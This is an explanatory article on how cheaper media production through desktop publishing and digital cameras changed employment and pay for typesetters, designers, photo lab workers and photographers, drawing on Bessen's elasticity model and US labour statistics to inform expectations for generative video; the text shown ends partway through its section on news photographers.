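# How past collapses in media production costs changed creative work, and what they predict for generative video

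## How cheaper production can raise or cut creative employment

Since the 1980s, new technologies have made several kinds of media far cheaper to produce. Desktop publishing let people typeset and lay out pages on a personal computer. Digital cameras eliminated film and much of the work of developing it. Online stock photo marketplaces let magazines and advertisers license an existing picture for a small fee instead of commissioning a new one. The effects of each change appear in data on employment, wages or creators' incomes. Generative video is the latest of these technologies. It uses an AI model to make moving images, often with sound and speech, from text, pictures or clips, without a film crew or hand animation. Data from the earlier changes are among the few sources of evidence on how it may affect paid creative work.

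When a kind of media becomes ten times cheaper to make, employment in making it can rise or fall. Each item needs less labour, which cuts jobs, but the lower price also attracts new buyers and new uses, which creates jobs. Economists have a simple formula for the net effect, but much of the difficulty in the historical cases comes from factors it leaves out.

An occupation is a set of tasks, such as setting type or colour-correcting a shot. Displacement occurs when an occupation loses paid work because a tool, or other workers using the tool, now does that occupation's tasks. Augmentation occurs when a tool lets workers produce more and demand for them holds or grows. Occupational substitution combines the two, because workers in one occupation use a new tool to take over the work of another.

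A tool's ability to perform a task does not determine whether creative employment rises or falls. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) models a worker's output as one divided by the total time needed for all the tasks in a unit of work. If colour correction takes a fifth of an editor's hours and software eliminates that work, the editor's output rises by a quarter. To make the editor ten times as productive, a tool would have to remove nine-tenths of the hours.

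### Output, price and demand

If each worker turns out A items and buyers want D(p) items at price p, the number of workers the industry needs is

L = D(p) / A

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, combines this with a competitive market in which labour is the only cost, so the price equals the wage divided by output per worker, p = w/A. A better tool raises A, which affects employment in two ways. Each item takes less labour to make, but the price also falls, so people buy more items.

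The price elasticity of demand (e) measures that second effect as the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Employment rises if e is above 1, because sales then grow faster than labour per item shrinks, and falls if e is below 1.

If labour per item falls by 90%, wages hold steady and sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers, output per worker rises tenfold and the price drops to a tenth. If the elasticity of demand, e, stays constant over that price range, sales grow by a factor of 10^e and employment changes by a factor of 10^e/10, or 10^(e−1).

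| Price elasticity | Items sold, compared with before | Jobs, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The same tool can therefore eliminate two-thirds of the jobs in an occupation or triple them, depending on how buyers respond. The outcome for bank tellers was close to the middle row. Bessen (2015), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that cash machines cut the number of tellers needed in an average urban US branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Together, these changes would leave about 93% of the original teller jobs.

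Elasticity rarely stays constant, because people value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. When most uses are still too expensive, a price cut makes many of them affordable at once. Once buyers have nearly all they want, further cuts increase demand very little. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand in the United States fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Productivity kept rising in all three industries, while employment grew for decades and then shrank.

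A 90% price fall can take a market through much of that cycle at once. On the exponential demand curve, one of those Bessen considers, elasticity falls in proportion to price, so an elasticity of 2 would drop to 0.2. Sales would rise about sixfold, and employment would fall to roughly 60% of its old level. If elasticity had stayed at 2, employment would have risen tenfold. On the exponential curve, a tenfold price fall leaves more jobs than before only if elasticity starts above about 2.6. Elasticity measured in the first years of a price collapse is therefore a poor predictor of final employment.

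### What the formula leaves out

Labour is rarely the only cost, since productions also need equipment, premises, travel and marketing. Suppose labour makes up half the price and the other half does not change. Cutting labour per item by 90% then lowers the price by only 45%. An elasticity of 1.5 tripled employment when labour was the only cost, but here sales rise to about two and a half times their previous level and employment falls to about a quarter. Keeping employment level would require an elasticity of about 3.9. If a distributor or platform keeps the whole saving and the price does not change, employment falls to a tenth whatever the elasticity.

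The formula also applies only if each item still takes some human work to produce. Once a tool performs every task in an occupation, extra demand for the product no longer creates jobs in that occupation. This has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as boardinghouse keeper, dwindled because people stopped wanting the service.

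Jobs with few tasks are at greater risk from automation. Alex Imas and a co-author point out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that automating one task out of twenty leaves an employer paying a worker to do the other nineteen, while automating the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Employers therefore have the most reason to invest in automation where few tasks are left. In a job with many tasks, the worker can spend the time saved on the other tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this inside firms in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. AI reduced demand for occupations whose tasks it could do, but less so where exposure to AI was concentrated in a few tasks. The overall effect on employment was modest because the firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour.

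Most media products also involve several occupations, and a new tool can change which of them does the work. Desktop publishing moved page composition from typesetters to graphic designers. Bessen measures this effect with a second elasticity, the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily employers switch from one occupation's services to another's when their relative cost changes. If this elasticity is higher than the price elasticity of demand for the product, a tool that speeds up one occupation takes work away from the others, even when sales of the product grow. One trade can therefore lose many of its jobs without a drop in the industry's total employment.

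Sometimes customers take over a task, as when airline travellers use a ticket kiosk instead of an agent. Bessen distinguishes this self-service from automation because the labour has moved to the customer and may even have increased. The distinction hardly matters to the agent, because travellers do the remaining work without pay.

A tool that makes a craft easier also lets in people who could not have practised it before, as when amateurs with digital cameras entered the market for stock photographs. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, distinguishes tools that take over the less expert parts of a job, which can raise the specialist's wage, from tools that open expert skills to more people, which can lower it. New entrants can reduce each person's earnings even when total spending grows. In the earlier case with an elasticity of 1.5,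 total spending on the product and the labour it pays for both rise to 3.2 times their previous level. If ten times as many people now share that money, each earns about a third of what a practitioner earned before, even though a count of people in the trade would show large growth.

New tools can also increase wage dispersion, the gap between high and low earners within one occupation. It is often measured as the ratio of the 90th percentile wage (the wage that nine in ten workers fall below) to the median. In Bessen's account, dispersion grows because a new tool takes time and money to learn. The most skilled workers gain most from the tool, so they learn it first, and their extra output lowers the price of the service. At that price, learning the tool is no longer worthwhile for less skilled workers. Those already in the occupation keep working the old way, because they are already trained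 and would lose more by switching to other work, but few workers with similar skills join them. If the more skilled worker was originally 1.5 times as productive as the less skilled one, and only the more skilled worker adopts a tool that doubles output, the pay ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 3.

Old and new methods can coexist like this for a long time. In 1997, 77% of US workers were in occupations where between 10% and 90% of people used a computer.

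### Bessen's study of US occupations, 1980 to 2013

In a 2016 paper, Bessen tested these ideas on the whole US economy. He took hours worked and wages in 317 occupations from the 1980, 1990 and 2000 censuses and the Census Bureau's 2013 American Community Survey. He measured how far computers had automated each occupation by the share of its workers who said in a household survey that they used a computer at work. He then examined whether computer-heavy occupations had grown faster or slower than the rest.

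Employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more. At the average level of use, where 42% of workers used computers, computer use was associated with an extra 1.7% of employment growth a year. This estimate controls for how easily employers could send the work abroad, and it falls to 1.06% without that control.

Bessen then accounted for computer use by other occupations in the same industry. The more those others used computers, the more slowly an occupation grew. This substitution cancelled most of the gain, leaving 0.45% a year. In a plain-language summary, he described the pattern as people with machines replacing other people. Without the allowance for work sent abroad, the remaining gain is not statistically different from zero. The estimates do rule out a large overall loss of jobs from computers in those decades.

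The association also varied by wage level. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where 17% of workers used computers, computer use was associated with a net employment loss of 0.43% a year. Middle- and high-wage occupations gained, and 70% of workers in the best-paid quarter used computers. Liu et al. (2025) find a similar pattern over a much longer period, with technological innovation consistently raising demand for better-paid occupations and those that require more education.

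Wage gaps within occupations widened where computer use was high. Pay at the 90th percentile of the whole workforce grew 0.59% a year faster than median pay from 1990 to 2013. Bessen calculates that the difference would have been 0.33% without the part associated with computers, so computer use accounts for about 45% of the widening. It accounts for 38% of the widening between the median and the 10th percentile.

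Bessen found little evidence that pay gaps widened because technology lets a few stars serve the entire market, although this explanation sounds especially plausible for entertainers and artists. In a narrow group of occupations where stars might dominate, which included actors, directors, designers and photographers alongside doctors and lawyers, the extra widening between median and 90th-percentile pay was small and statistically insignificant. A broader group showed less widening than other occupations. The difficulty of learning new technology fits these results better, although this comparison would miss a star effect confined to the very top earners.

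Bessen calls his analysis "not strictly causal". Faster growth in one decade did not predict heavier computer use in the next, which counts against the idea that occupations bought more computers because they were growing, but a third factor could still have caused both the growth and the computer use. He dropped 24 occupations that did not appear in every year, which would include any that had vanished, though together they held less than 3% of workers. He also left out the self-employed, which is a serious gap when applying his results to creative trades.

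### What the two main US surveys count

Official US figures on creative occupations come mostly from two surveys that define work differently. One, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, collects data from employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, it samples about 1.1 million workplaces and excludes the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms. It counts jobs, so someone on two payrolls appears twice.

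The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, it counts people as employed if they did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week or worked in their own business. It counts each person once, under the job that took the most hours. The CPS therefore includes freelancers, but it samples few people in small occupations. When Bessen broke down its computer-use answers by occupation and industry, many combinations had no respondents, so he filled them in from averages.

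If a newspaper dismisses a staff photographer who then goes freelance, the OEWS count of photographers falls by one, while the CPS count stays the same. If the freelance income is half the old salary, neither survey's wage figures show the drop, because the CPS also excludes all self-employed people from its earnings data. A teacher who sells pictures at weekends is counted as a teacher in both surveys, however many she sells. A photographer who incorporates a one-person business usually moves into the CPS category of wage and salary workers, even if the work stays the same.

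The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographers* page lists 151,200 jobs in 2024 and notes that many photographers are self-employed. The job count, from the bureau's projections office, includes them, but the median pay of $42,520 a year covers only employees because it comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey.

OEWS is also slow to show change. Each release pools six rounds of data from three years, so the May 2025 figures include data from as far back as November 2022. If a tool had transformed an occupation in the summer of 2024, only two of those six rounds would have been collected afterwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* warn that sudden shifts show up only gradually. The bureau does not encourage comparisons over time, partly because occupational definitions keep changing.

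When one occupation absorbs another's tasks, employment figures depend on how mixed jobs are classified. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts an employee who does the work of two occupations under the one that requires more skill or, if the skills are equal, the one that takes more time, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* handbook. A designer who starts setting type can therefore still be counted as a designer, while the typesetter whose work she has taken over drops out of the figures.

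## Desktop publishing: typesetters and graphic designers

Until the mid-1980s, printing a text usually required a typesetter, who turned the manuscript into lines of type of the right size, width and spacing. Other specialists then assembled the type and pictures into pages. By the mid-2000s, designers, editors and office staff were doing most of this work on personal computers. Typesetting had nearly vanished as a separate job, while graphic design had grown.

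### Making a page before 1985

A graphic designer in 1980 planned pages but did not produce them. According to Bessen, the designer drew a layout and sent it to typesetters and compositors, who assembled the page. The designer then marked revisions on it and sent it back for them to redo.

*Out of Sorts* (Brown, 2022), a history of typographic work, describes how pages were produced before desktop publishing, when no one saw the complete design until it was printed. The designer wrote instructions on the size, weight and spacing of the type and sent them with the text to a typesetting shop. Operators there retyped the whole text, even if the author had already typed it, and decided how to space the lines and hyphenate the words. Most of them had also trained as proofreaders. Other workers cut up the finished columns of type and pasted them onto boards. The designer taped photocopies in place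 to show where pictures belonged and added notes on colour. Prepress workers, who handled everything between the layout and the printing press, then combined the negatives of text and pictures (known as stripping) and made the printing plates.

Clients paid for all of this. An article in the trade magazine PIworld lists camera work, paste-ups, scans and repeated rounds of proofs among the charges they faced before printing began.

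### Phototypesetting and the typesetters' union

Typesetters had already changed technology once before desktop publishing. From the late nineteenth century, newspapers set their text on the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast lines of type from molten metal. Phototypesetting, which spread in the 1960s and 1970s, formed the letters on film or photographic paper instead. Its effects are easy to confuse with those of desktop publishing because both reduced the number of skilled typesetters.

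The International Typographical Union (ITU) slowed the first change considerably. According to Brown, its contracts banned equipment that ran Linotypes from coded tape, so members retyped even the print-ready stories that arrived from news agencies. In 1964 the New York City local allowed newspapers to use outside tape if they paid all the profit from the new machinery into a union automation fund. Many firms found that price too high, but the contract opened the way to similar agreements on phototypesetting and computers. During the 1970s the union made concessions on technology in return for job and pension security for its existing members. It also tried to arrange retraining or early retirement.

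These agreements covered only unionised workplaces, and the new machines did not need a Linotype operator. Publishers had known they could manage without one since a strike from November 1947 to September 1949. The *Chicago Tribune* kept publishing during the strike by having typists produce the columns on special typewriters, while other staff pasted up the pages and photographed them. The strikers won most of their demands, but 47 regional newspapers had sent people to Chicago in the first month to watch how the process worked. In 1977 the makers of the AlphaComp, a phototypesetting machine for offices, advertised that a secretary could match an experienced typesetter "after only a couple hours instruction".

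Commercial typesetting shops adopted phototypesetting with a mostly non-union workforce, which included more women and people of colour than the International Typographical Union did. The workforce also changed at New York City newspapers after computerised typesetting arrived in the mid-1970s. Eve Hochwald found in a dissertation that skilled manual jobs, traditionally held by men, were replaced partly by clerical jobs that employers regarded as women's work and partly by professional and technical jobs.

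The *New York Times* set its last pages in metal on 1 July 1978. The International Typographical Union (ITU) dissolved in 1986, about a year after desktop publishing reached the market, so desktop publishing can have had little to do with its decline. The union had already lost its hold on the trade because of phototypesetting. Typesetting remained a separate job under phototypesetting, however, because someone still had to retype every text.

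### What desktop publishing removed

Desktop publishing combined four products that appeared in 1984 and 1985. Apple's Macintosh computer showed a page on screen much as it would look in print. Aldus's PageMaker program let the user arrange text and pictures on that page. Adobe's PostScript language described the layout as instructions that any compatible printer could carry out at its own resolution. Apple's laser printer used PostScript to print a good proof in the office, and a professional typesetting machine could produce sharper final copy from the same file.

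The author's text could now go straight into the layout, so nobody had to retype it. Designers no longer wrote out type specifications, and no one needed scissors and paste. Printers still used film and plates for some years. Later systems sent the page directly to the plate, which removed most of the film work.

Typesetters could also have bought this software and worked faster with it, but the work went to designers instead. Bessen, who wrote an early desktop publishing program, explains that designers could try a change and see the result at once only if they ran the program themselves. They would have lost that advantage by sending each revision to a typesetter, even one with the same software.

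Few cost figures survive, and those that do come from recollections in the trade press. A PIworld columnist recalled that a large New York advertising agency, interviewed in 1990, had saved $100,000 on typesetting in its first year with desktop publishing. CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* compares a $200,000 scanner from 1980 with a far more capable one that later cost $1,000. These examples show large savings for some buyers, but they are not enough to calculate a price elasticity for finished pages.

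### Employment since the 1980s

No official series follows typesetters from 1980 to the present, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has changed its occupational categories. Typesetters once had their own code, *F736 Typesetters and Compositors*. By 2002 the bureau's employer survey counted them as prepress technicians, together with paste-up workers, camera operators, film strippers and photoengravers. Desktop publishers had a separate code among office occupations. By 2011 prepress technicians had a new code and a new definition, under which they format and proof material "submitted by designers and clients". The current graphic designer category excludes web and digital interface designers, whom the bureau counts among computer occupations.

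For the early years, the best available substitute is employment in trade shops, the independent firms that set type, separated colours and made plates for printers and publishers. The printing-trade site WhatTheyThink puts their workforce at 70,000 in 1987. The bureau's 1999 table for the same group of firms, *SIC 279*, lists 48,540 jobs. Its industry profile *Printing* implies about 27,000 in 2006, close to WhatTheyThink's later figure of 25,000.

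Trade shops lost three in ten of their jobs between 1987 and 1999. Employment in commercial printing kept growing until mid-1998, when it reached almost 830,000, so falling demand for print cannot explain the loss. By the time trade shops were down to 25,000 workers, employment in commercial printing had fallen back only to its 1986 or 1987 level. Desktop publishing is by far the most likely cause of the difference. The figures somewhat overstate the loss of work, because some of it moved to other employers. Print & Promo's *A Profile in Print* reports that many printers brought design and prepress teams in-house.

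Several causes acted together after 1998. Companies put newsletters and forms on the internet instead of printing them, and publishers had more books printed abroad. WhatTheyThink's *Number of Employees per US Commercial Printing Establishment* attributes the near-elimination of prepress departments to desktop publishing combined with direct-to-plate and digital printing. In 2006 the bureau forecast that printing industry employment would fall by 22% in ten years, with a 29% fall for the industry's prepress workers but only 10% for its press operators. It must therefore have expected new technology to eliminate more prepress jobs than the shrinking market alone would.

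The table shows the main occupations from 2002 onwards. The conversion to 2025 dollars uses the consumer price index. Job counts marked with an asterisk include the self-employed, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Occupation | Year | Jobs | Median annual pay | Pay in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepress technicians | 2002 | 89,370 | $31,160 | $55,800 |
| | 2011 | 43,430 | $37,060 | $53,000 |
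| | 2023 | 23,590 | $45,070 | $47,600 |
| Desktop publishers | 2006 | 32,000* | $34,130 | $54,500 |
| | 2010 | 22,600* | $36,610 | $54,100 |
| | 2020 | 7,090 | $47,560 | $59,200 |
| | 2025 | 3,350 | $55,290 | $55,290 |
| Graphic designers | 2010 | 279,200* | $43,500 | $64,200 |
| | 2020 | 201,440 | $53,380 | $66,400 |
| | 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 | $62,960 |

Nearly three-quarters of prepress jobs disappeared between 2002 and May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A fifth of the 2002 jobs had gone by May 2005, and about half by May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2002, May 2005 and May 2011).

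Household survey data also show a decline. In *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, the number of full-time prepress employees falls from 57,000 in 2000 to 6,000 in 2025. The estimates are erratic because the samples are small, rising from 14,000 in 2018 to 27,000 in 2019 and then falling to 12,000 in 2020.

Prepress pay fell too, most of all at the top. From 2002 to 2023, the median hourly wage dropped by about 15% after inflation. The 90th percentile dropped by about 26%, while the 10th percentile rose slightly. This would happen if software took over the hardest parts of the craft, because experienced workers could no longer charge extra for doing them. It would also happen if long-serving union members retired, and the wage data can't be used to separate the two effects. The median has recovered a little since, to $48,690 in May 2025,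 according to Wagedex, a site that republishes the bureau's data.

### The rise and fall of the desktop publisher

Desktop publishing also created a new occupation, the desktop publisher, who used layout software to turn other people's text and pictures into finished pages. The bureau's *Desktop Publishers*, a career guide with figures for 2006, lists "typographers" and "compositors" among the alternative job titles, so some were doing the typesetter's job with new tools. Employers generally set no educational requirement, and many people started by experimenting with the software.

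In the early 2000s, the bureau ranked desktop publishing among the fastest-growing occupations in the country and projected that it would grow by about two-thirds between 2000 and 2010. By 2006 it had cut its ten-year forecast to 1%. It explained that more people were learning basic page layout as part of other jobs, and that cheaper, more capable software would reduce the need for specialists. Organisations were also moving their publications online.

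The Bureau of Labor Statistics was right about the causes but greatly underestimated their effect. Employment, which it had expected to hold steady at 32,000, fell to 22,600 by 2010, a loss of 29% in four years. The bureau's *Desktop Publishers* guide with figures for 2010 forecast a further 15% decline over the next decade, which would have left about 19,300 jobs in 2020. The bureau's employer survey found 7,090 in May 2020. If the self-employed made up about a fifth of the total, as they did in 2025, there were still only about 9,000 jobs.

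Later forecasts were also too optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a 16% decline for 2018 to 2028 and a 12% decline for 2020 to 2030. The number of employees in the occupation then more than halved in five years, to 3,350 in May 2025, according to Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of the bureau's data. The bureau's *Desktop Publishers* page, which includes the self-employed, lists 4,600 jobs in 2025, 86% fewer than in 2006. The bureau forecasts a further 14% decline by 2035.

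A desktop publisher mainly offered the ability to use layout software, which few people had in 1990. Once designers and editors learned to use it too, an employer could save a whole salary by giving the remaining layout work to someone already on staff. The first people to master a new tool can therefore be in great demand for a decade or more, but their occupation may not last.

The median desktop publisher earned about the same in 2025 as in 2006 after inflation, even though six in seven of the jobs had gone. A median covers only people who still have the job, so it can hold steady while most of the occupation disappears. One likely reason it did so here is that the better-paid positions lasted longest. For example, law firms and other legal employers still had 150 desktop publishers, earning $101,050 on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and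 Wages, May 2023*.

### Did designers earn more?

Designers took on typesetters' work, but their average pay did not rise, Bessen wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2014. He argued that the typical designer worked in print and lacked good web and mobile skills. Wages had grown strongly for the top tenth of designers. Those with web and mobile skills, many of them self-taught, were earning six-figure salaries or freelance rates of $90 to $100 an hour. Bessen took this as a sign that a real shortage of skills can exist even when average wages are flat.

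Chemjobber (2014), a blogger who writes about chemistry careers, quoted the argument at length in *Hmmmm* and objected that Bessen had supplied no data set to support it. Bessen's article did chart pay gaps from 1982 to 2012, but for broad groups of occupations, not for designers alone.

Recent wage percentiles for graphic designers support only half of his account. Median pay has indeed stagnated. It was worth $64,200 in 2025 dollars in 2010, the base year of the bureau's *Graphic Designers* profile, and $62,960 in 2025. But the top tenth has not pulled away in the last few years:

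| May | Median | 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $53,380 | $93,440 | 1.75 |
| 2023 | $58,910 | $100,450 | 1.71 |
| 2024 | $61,300 | $103,030 | 1.68 |

From 2020 to 2024, graphic designers' median pay fell by about 5% after inflation, and pay at the 90th percentile fell by about 9%. The 2020 and 2023 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, including its May 2023 tables, and the 2024 figures come from a copy of the bureau's data in *Graphic Designers salary* on bls-wages.pages.dev.

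This does not refute Bessen. His data end in 2012 and, more importantly, the designers he described as gaining, those with web and mobile skills, now largely belong to a different statistical category. Adobe reports median pay of $104,000 for web and digital interface designers in May 2025, about what a graphic designer at the 90th percentile earns. From 2015 to 2025, web designers' median pay rose 17.8% after inflation, while graphic designers' fell 1.2%. The comparison is imperfect, because Adobe took the 2015 figure from the older category of web developers, and nobody knows how many of today's web designers began in print. Still, the pay gap that Bessen saw within one occupation now appears mainly between graphic designers and web designers.

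All of these series begin in 2010 or later, long after designers took over typesetting, so they cannot show whether designers earned more when they first took on this work. In the years they cover, the extra work has not kept pay rising.

The number of designers has also stopped growing. In 2010 the bureau expected 37,300 more graphic design jobs by 2020, an increase of 13%. Instead the total, including the self-employed, was 265,900 in 2024, about 5% below its 2010 level. Jobs counted in the employer survey then fell 7.7% in a single year, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025. That drop came as image generators were spreading and has little to do with desktop publishing.

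### What happened to the typesetters

Records of what typesetters did next are scarce. In Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment*, Bessen recalls that many learned computer skills and became desktop publishers. He gives no number, and the occupation was too small to have employed them all. Trade shops alone had about 43,000 fewer jobs in 2006 than in 1987, while the whole country had 32,000 desktop publishers, some of whom had never set type by older methods. Typesetters who became desktop publishers in mid-career then saw that occupation collapse too.

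Union membership made a large difference to how workers fared. ITU members at newspapers lost their craft to phototypesetting, but many had contracts that protected their jobs and pensions. Brown concludes that the heaviest losses from the 1980s onwards would have fallen on non-union phototypesetting shops. Workers there had no such contracts, and many were lower-paid women whom employers had brought in during the previous change.

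A Dutch study gives some idea of how much automation costs workers. Bessen and colleagues followed about five million workers at nearly 36,500 companies from 2000 to 2016. According to a summary by Boston University School of Law, workers whose employers invested in automation lost, on average, the equivalent of 11% of one year's earnings over the following five years. Dutch unemployment, disability and welfare benefits offset only 13% of that loss.

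Typesetters in trade shops probably did worse than workers at the Dutch companies that bought new machinery. Those companies were investing in their own business and could move some staff to other tasks. A typesetting shop's customers bought the new equipment themselves and stopped sending orders, and the shop had no other work to offer its typesetters.

### Who does the work now

Much of the typesetter's work went to people whose job titles did not change. The bureau's *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, which uses 2006 figures, describes this work moving from printing plants to advertising agencies, design firms and large corporations. By then, print shops' customers did much of the typesetting and layout themselves and sent in finished files. At newspapers, writers and editors composed more of the pages. The bureau judged that desktop publishing had already eliminated most typesetting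 and composition jobs tied to older technology.

Some of this work came back to the printers. Print & Promo describes secretaries and bookkeepers who designed their own pages without training in layout or the software. Printers spent hundreds of unpaid hours repairing the files before they began to charge for the service. The labour involved in making a page therefore fell by less than the decline in typesetting jobs suggests. Office workers took on part of it, and occupational surveys do not count the time they spent on layout as typesetting.

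Designers took on the most skilled part of typesetting. Brown points out that they became responsible for everything from the details of individual letters to the organisation of whole books, and he rejects the idea that automation simply eliminated typesetting. Software handles some of the work, such as fitting words into a line, but a person still has to choose the type and judge the result.

Cheaper page production also encouraged more publishing. According to WhatTheyThink, employment in book, magazine and miscellaneous publishing grew from 176,000 in 1987 to 300,000 by the time trade shop employment had fallen to 25,000, and another 50,000 or so people ran very small publishing businesses. Typesetters did not share in that growth, because their work had passed to designers and office staff. Desktop publishers later lost work in the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes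 the occupation's continuing decline partly to graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly doing page layout themselves.

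## Digital cameras: photo labs, news photographers and freelancers

When digital cameras replaced film in the 2000s, photo labs lost most of their work, much as typesetting shops had. Newspapers cut their photographers faster than their reporters. But the total number of photographers in the United States rose, because many more people became self-employed.

### What digital capture removed and what it left

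A photographer using film paid for each roll and then for developing and prints. In a career guide with figures for 2006, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that processing colour film required expensive equipment and exacting conditions, so photographers often sent it to a lab. Those who processed their own film had to buy more equipment and learn to use it. Either way, photographers didn't know whether a shot had failed until the film was developed. They could take extra frames in case one failed, but each frame cost money.

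With a digital camera, the photographer can check a picture immediately and take another at almost no cost. The file can reach an editor on another continent minutes later.

The new cameras did little to reduce the rest of a photographer's work. Photographers still had to travel, set up lights, get permission to work on private premises and sometimes wait for hours in bad weather. They also had to find clients, agree a price and help people relax in front of the camera. The bureau reported that most photographers spent only a small part of their working time taking pictures. Their most common activities were editing images on a computer and, if they were self-employed, looking for new business. Labs had previously done some of this editing, and photographers took it over as designers had taken over typesetting.

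Digital capture made amateur photography much cheaper but professional photography only somewhat cheaper. If film and processing made up a fifth of a wedding photographer's price, eliminating them would lower that price by at most a fifth. For a family on holiday, film and processing were almost the whole cost of a picture, because nobody charged for taking it.

### When photographers switched

Professionals switched to digital cameras first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators* reported, in an edition with figures for 2002, that the cameras were spreading rapidly among professionals and advanced amateurs, while most casual photographers still used film. A later edition, with figures for 2006, reported that digital cameras had become standard among professionals and were catching on quickly with amateurs.

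Unlike other photographers, most fine-art photographers still used film in the late 2010s, according to *Employment Outlook for Photographers*, a career site's copy of the bureau's forecast for 2016 to 2026.

The bureau did not give separate dates for news and wedding photographers. Newspapers had the strongest reason to change early, because they had daily deadlines and could now receive pictures without waiting for film. Wedding photographers rarely needed to deliver pictures the same day, and gained mainly from lower film bills and the chance to retake a failed group portrait before the guests left.

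### Photo labs

Photofinishing firms, which develop film and print pictures, lost more than half their jobs between 2000 and 2005. The figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Other Services (Except Public Administration): Photofinishing* and include the self-employed.

| Year | Jobs in photofinishing |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 80,600 |
| 1995 | 73,000 |
| 2000 | 71,000 |
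| 2002 | 54,900 |
| 2005 | 31,900 |
| 2010 | 14,600 |
| 2016 | 10,200 |
| 2024 | 6,700 |

One-hour photo shops almost disappeared. They had 17,320 employees in 2000 and 437 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025). Manufacturers of photographic film, paper and chemicals cut their workforce by 85% over the same period.

Early job losses at photofinishing firms overstate the fall in lab work, because some of that work moved into shops. Employment at these firms halved between 2002 and 2006, but the number of people who developed and printed pictures for any employer fell only from 82,000 to 73,000. About four in ten of the workers who ran processing machines were in retail in 2002, mostly in general merchandise stores and drug stores. By 2006 seven in ten were in retail, and shops had gained roughly 12,000 of these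 workers.

The shop jobs did not last either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,770 employees in the whole occupation in May 2023. Its *Data for Occupations Not Covered in Detail* puts the total at 5,300 jobs in 2025, 93% fewer than in 2006.

People took far more pictures once each one was free, but this created almost no work for photo lab employees. A digital picture needs no developing, and its owner can look at it on a screen without ordering a print. Customers who did want prints could make them at home, order them online or use a self-service machine in a shop.

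Median pay rose among the few lab workers who remained. In 2006 the median was $9.38 an hour for machine operators and $11.19 for workers who did retouching and other delicate tasks, or about $15 and $18 in 2025 dollars. In 2025 the median for both groups combined was $40,610 a year, or about $19.50 an hour for a full-time worker. As with desktop publishers, the median covers only people still in the occupation, and it probably rose because the simplest and worst-paid jobs, such as running a printing machine in a drug store, disappeared first.

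Household surveys give a confusing picture of such a small occupation. Data USA's *Photographic process workers & processing machine operators*, which draws on a census survey, reports an average wage of $85,430 in 2024 and lists computer systems design as the most common employer. The bureau's employer survey found an average of $41,900 in 2023, and most of the leading employers were in photography and personal services. Some people in the census category probably work in digital imaging and have never processed film.

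### News photographers

Newspapers cut their photographers deeply, but they also cut everyone else. Anderson (2013), in *At newspapers, photographers feel the brunt of job cuts*, compared groups of staff using the American Society of News Editors' annual census of newsrooms:

| Newspaper staff | 2000 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographers, artists and videographers | 6,171 | 3,493 | −43% |
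| Reporters and writers | 25,593 | 17,422 | −32% |
| Copy and layout editors, online producers | 10,901 | 7,980 | −27% |

Newspapers were losing readers and advertisers to the internet throughout this period. By 2012 they had 38,000 full-time editorial staff, the fewest since the newsroom census began in 1978 (Pew Research Center, 2013). Newspaper publishers cut 79% of all their jobs between 2000 and 2024, including jobs in printing, sales and delivery, and most of the jobs cut had nothing to do with photography.

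Comparing visual staff with other newsroom staff roughly separates the effect of cameras from that of lost advertising. If newspapers had cut photographers, artists and videographers at the same rate as reporters, about 4,200 would have remained in 2012. The actual number was about 700 lower, so only a quarter of the loss was specific to visual staff. If copy editors are the comparison instead, the share is just under two-fifths. The newspapers' general decline can therefore account for most of the lost jobs.

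Cameras explain only part of the remaining quarter to two-fifths. Donald Winslow of the National Press Photographers Association told Anderson that some of the people laid off were veterans whose relatively high salaries made them tempting targets. The newsroom census also groups photographers with artists, whose work depended on other tools.

Most of the gap in job losses between newspaper photographers and reporters opened after 2010. From 2010 to 2012, newspapers cut 18% of their visual staff but only 6% of their reporters. Working backwards from those rates gives declines of about 31% for visual staff and 28% for reporters over the preceding decade. Digital cameras were already standard among professionals by 2006, so if professionals' own cameras had made staff photographers redundant, the gap should have appeared sooner.

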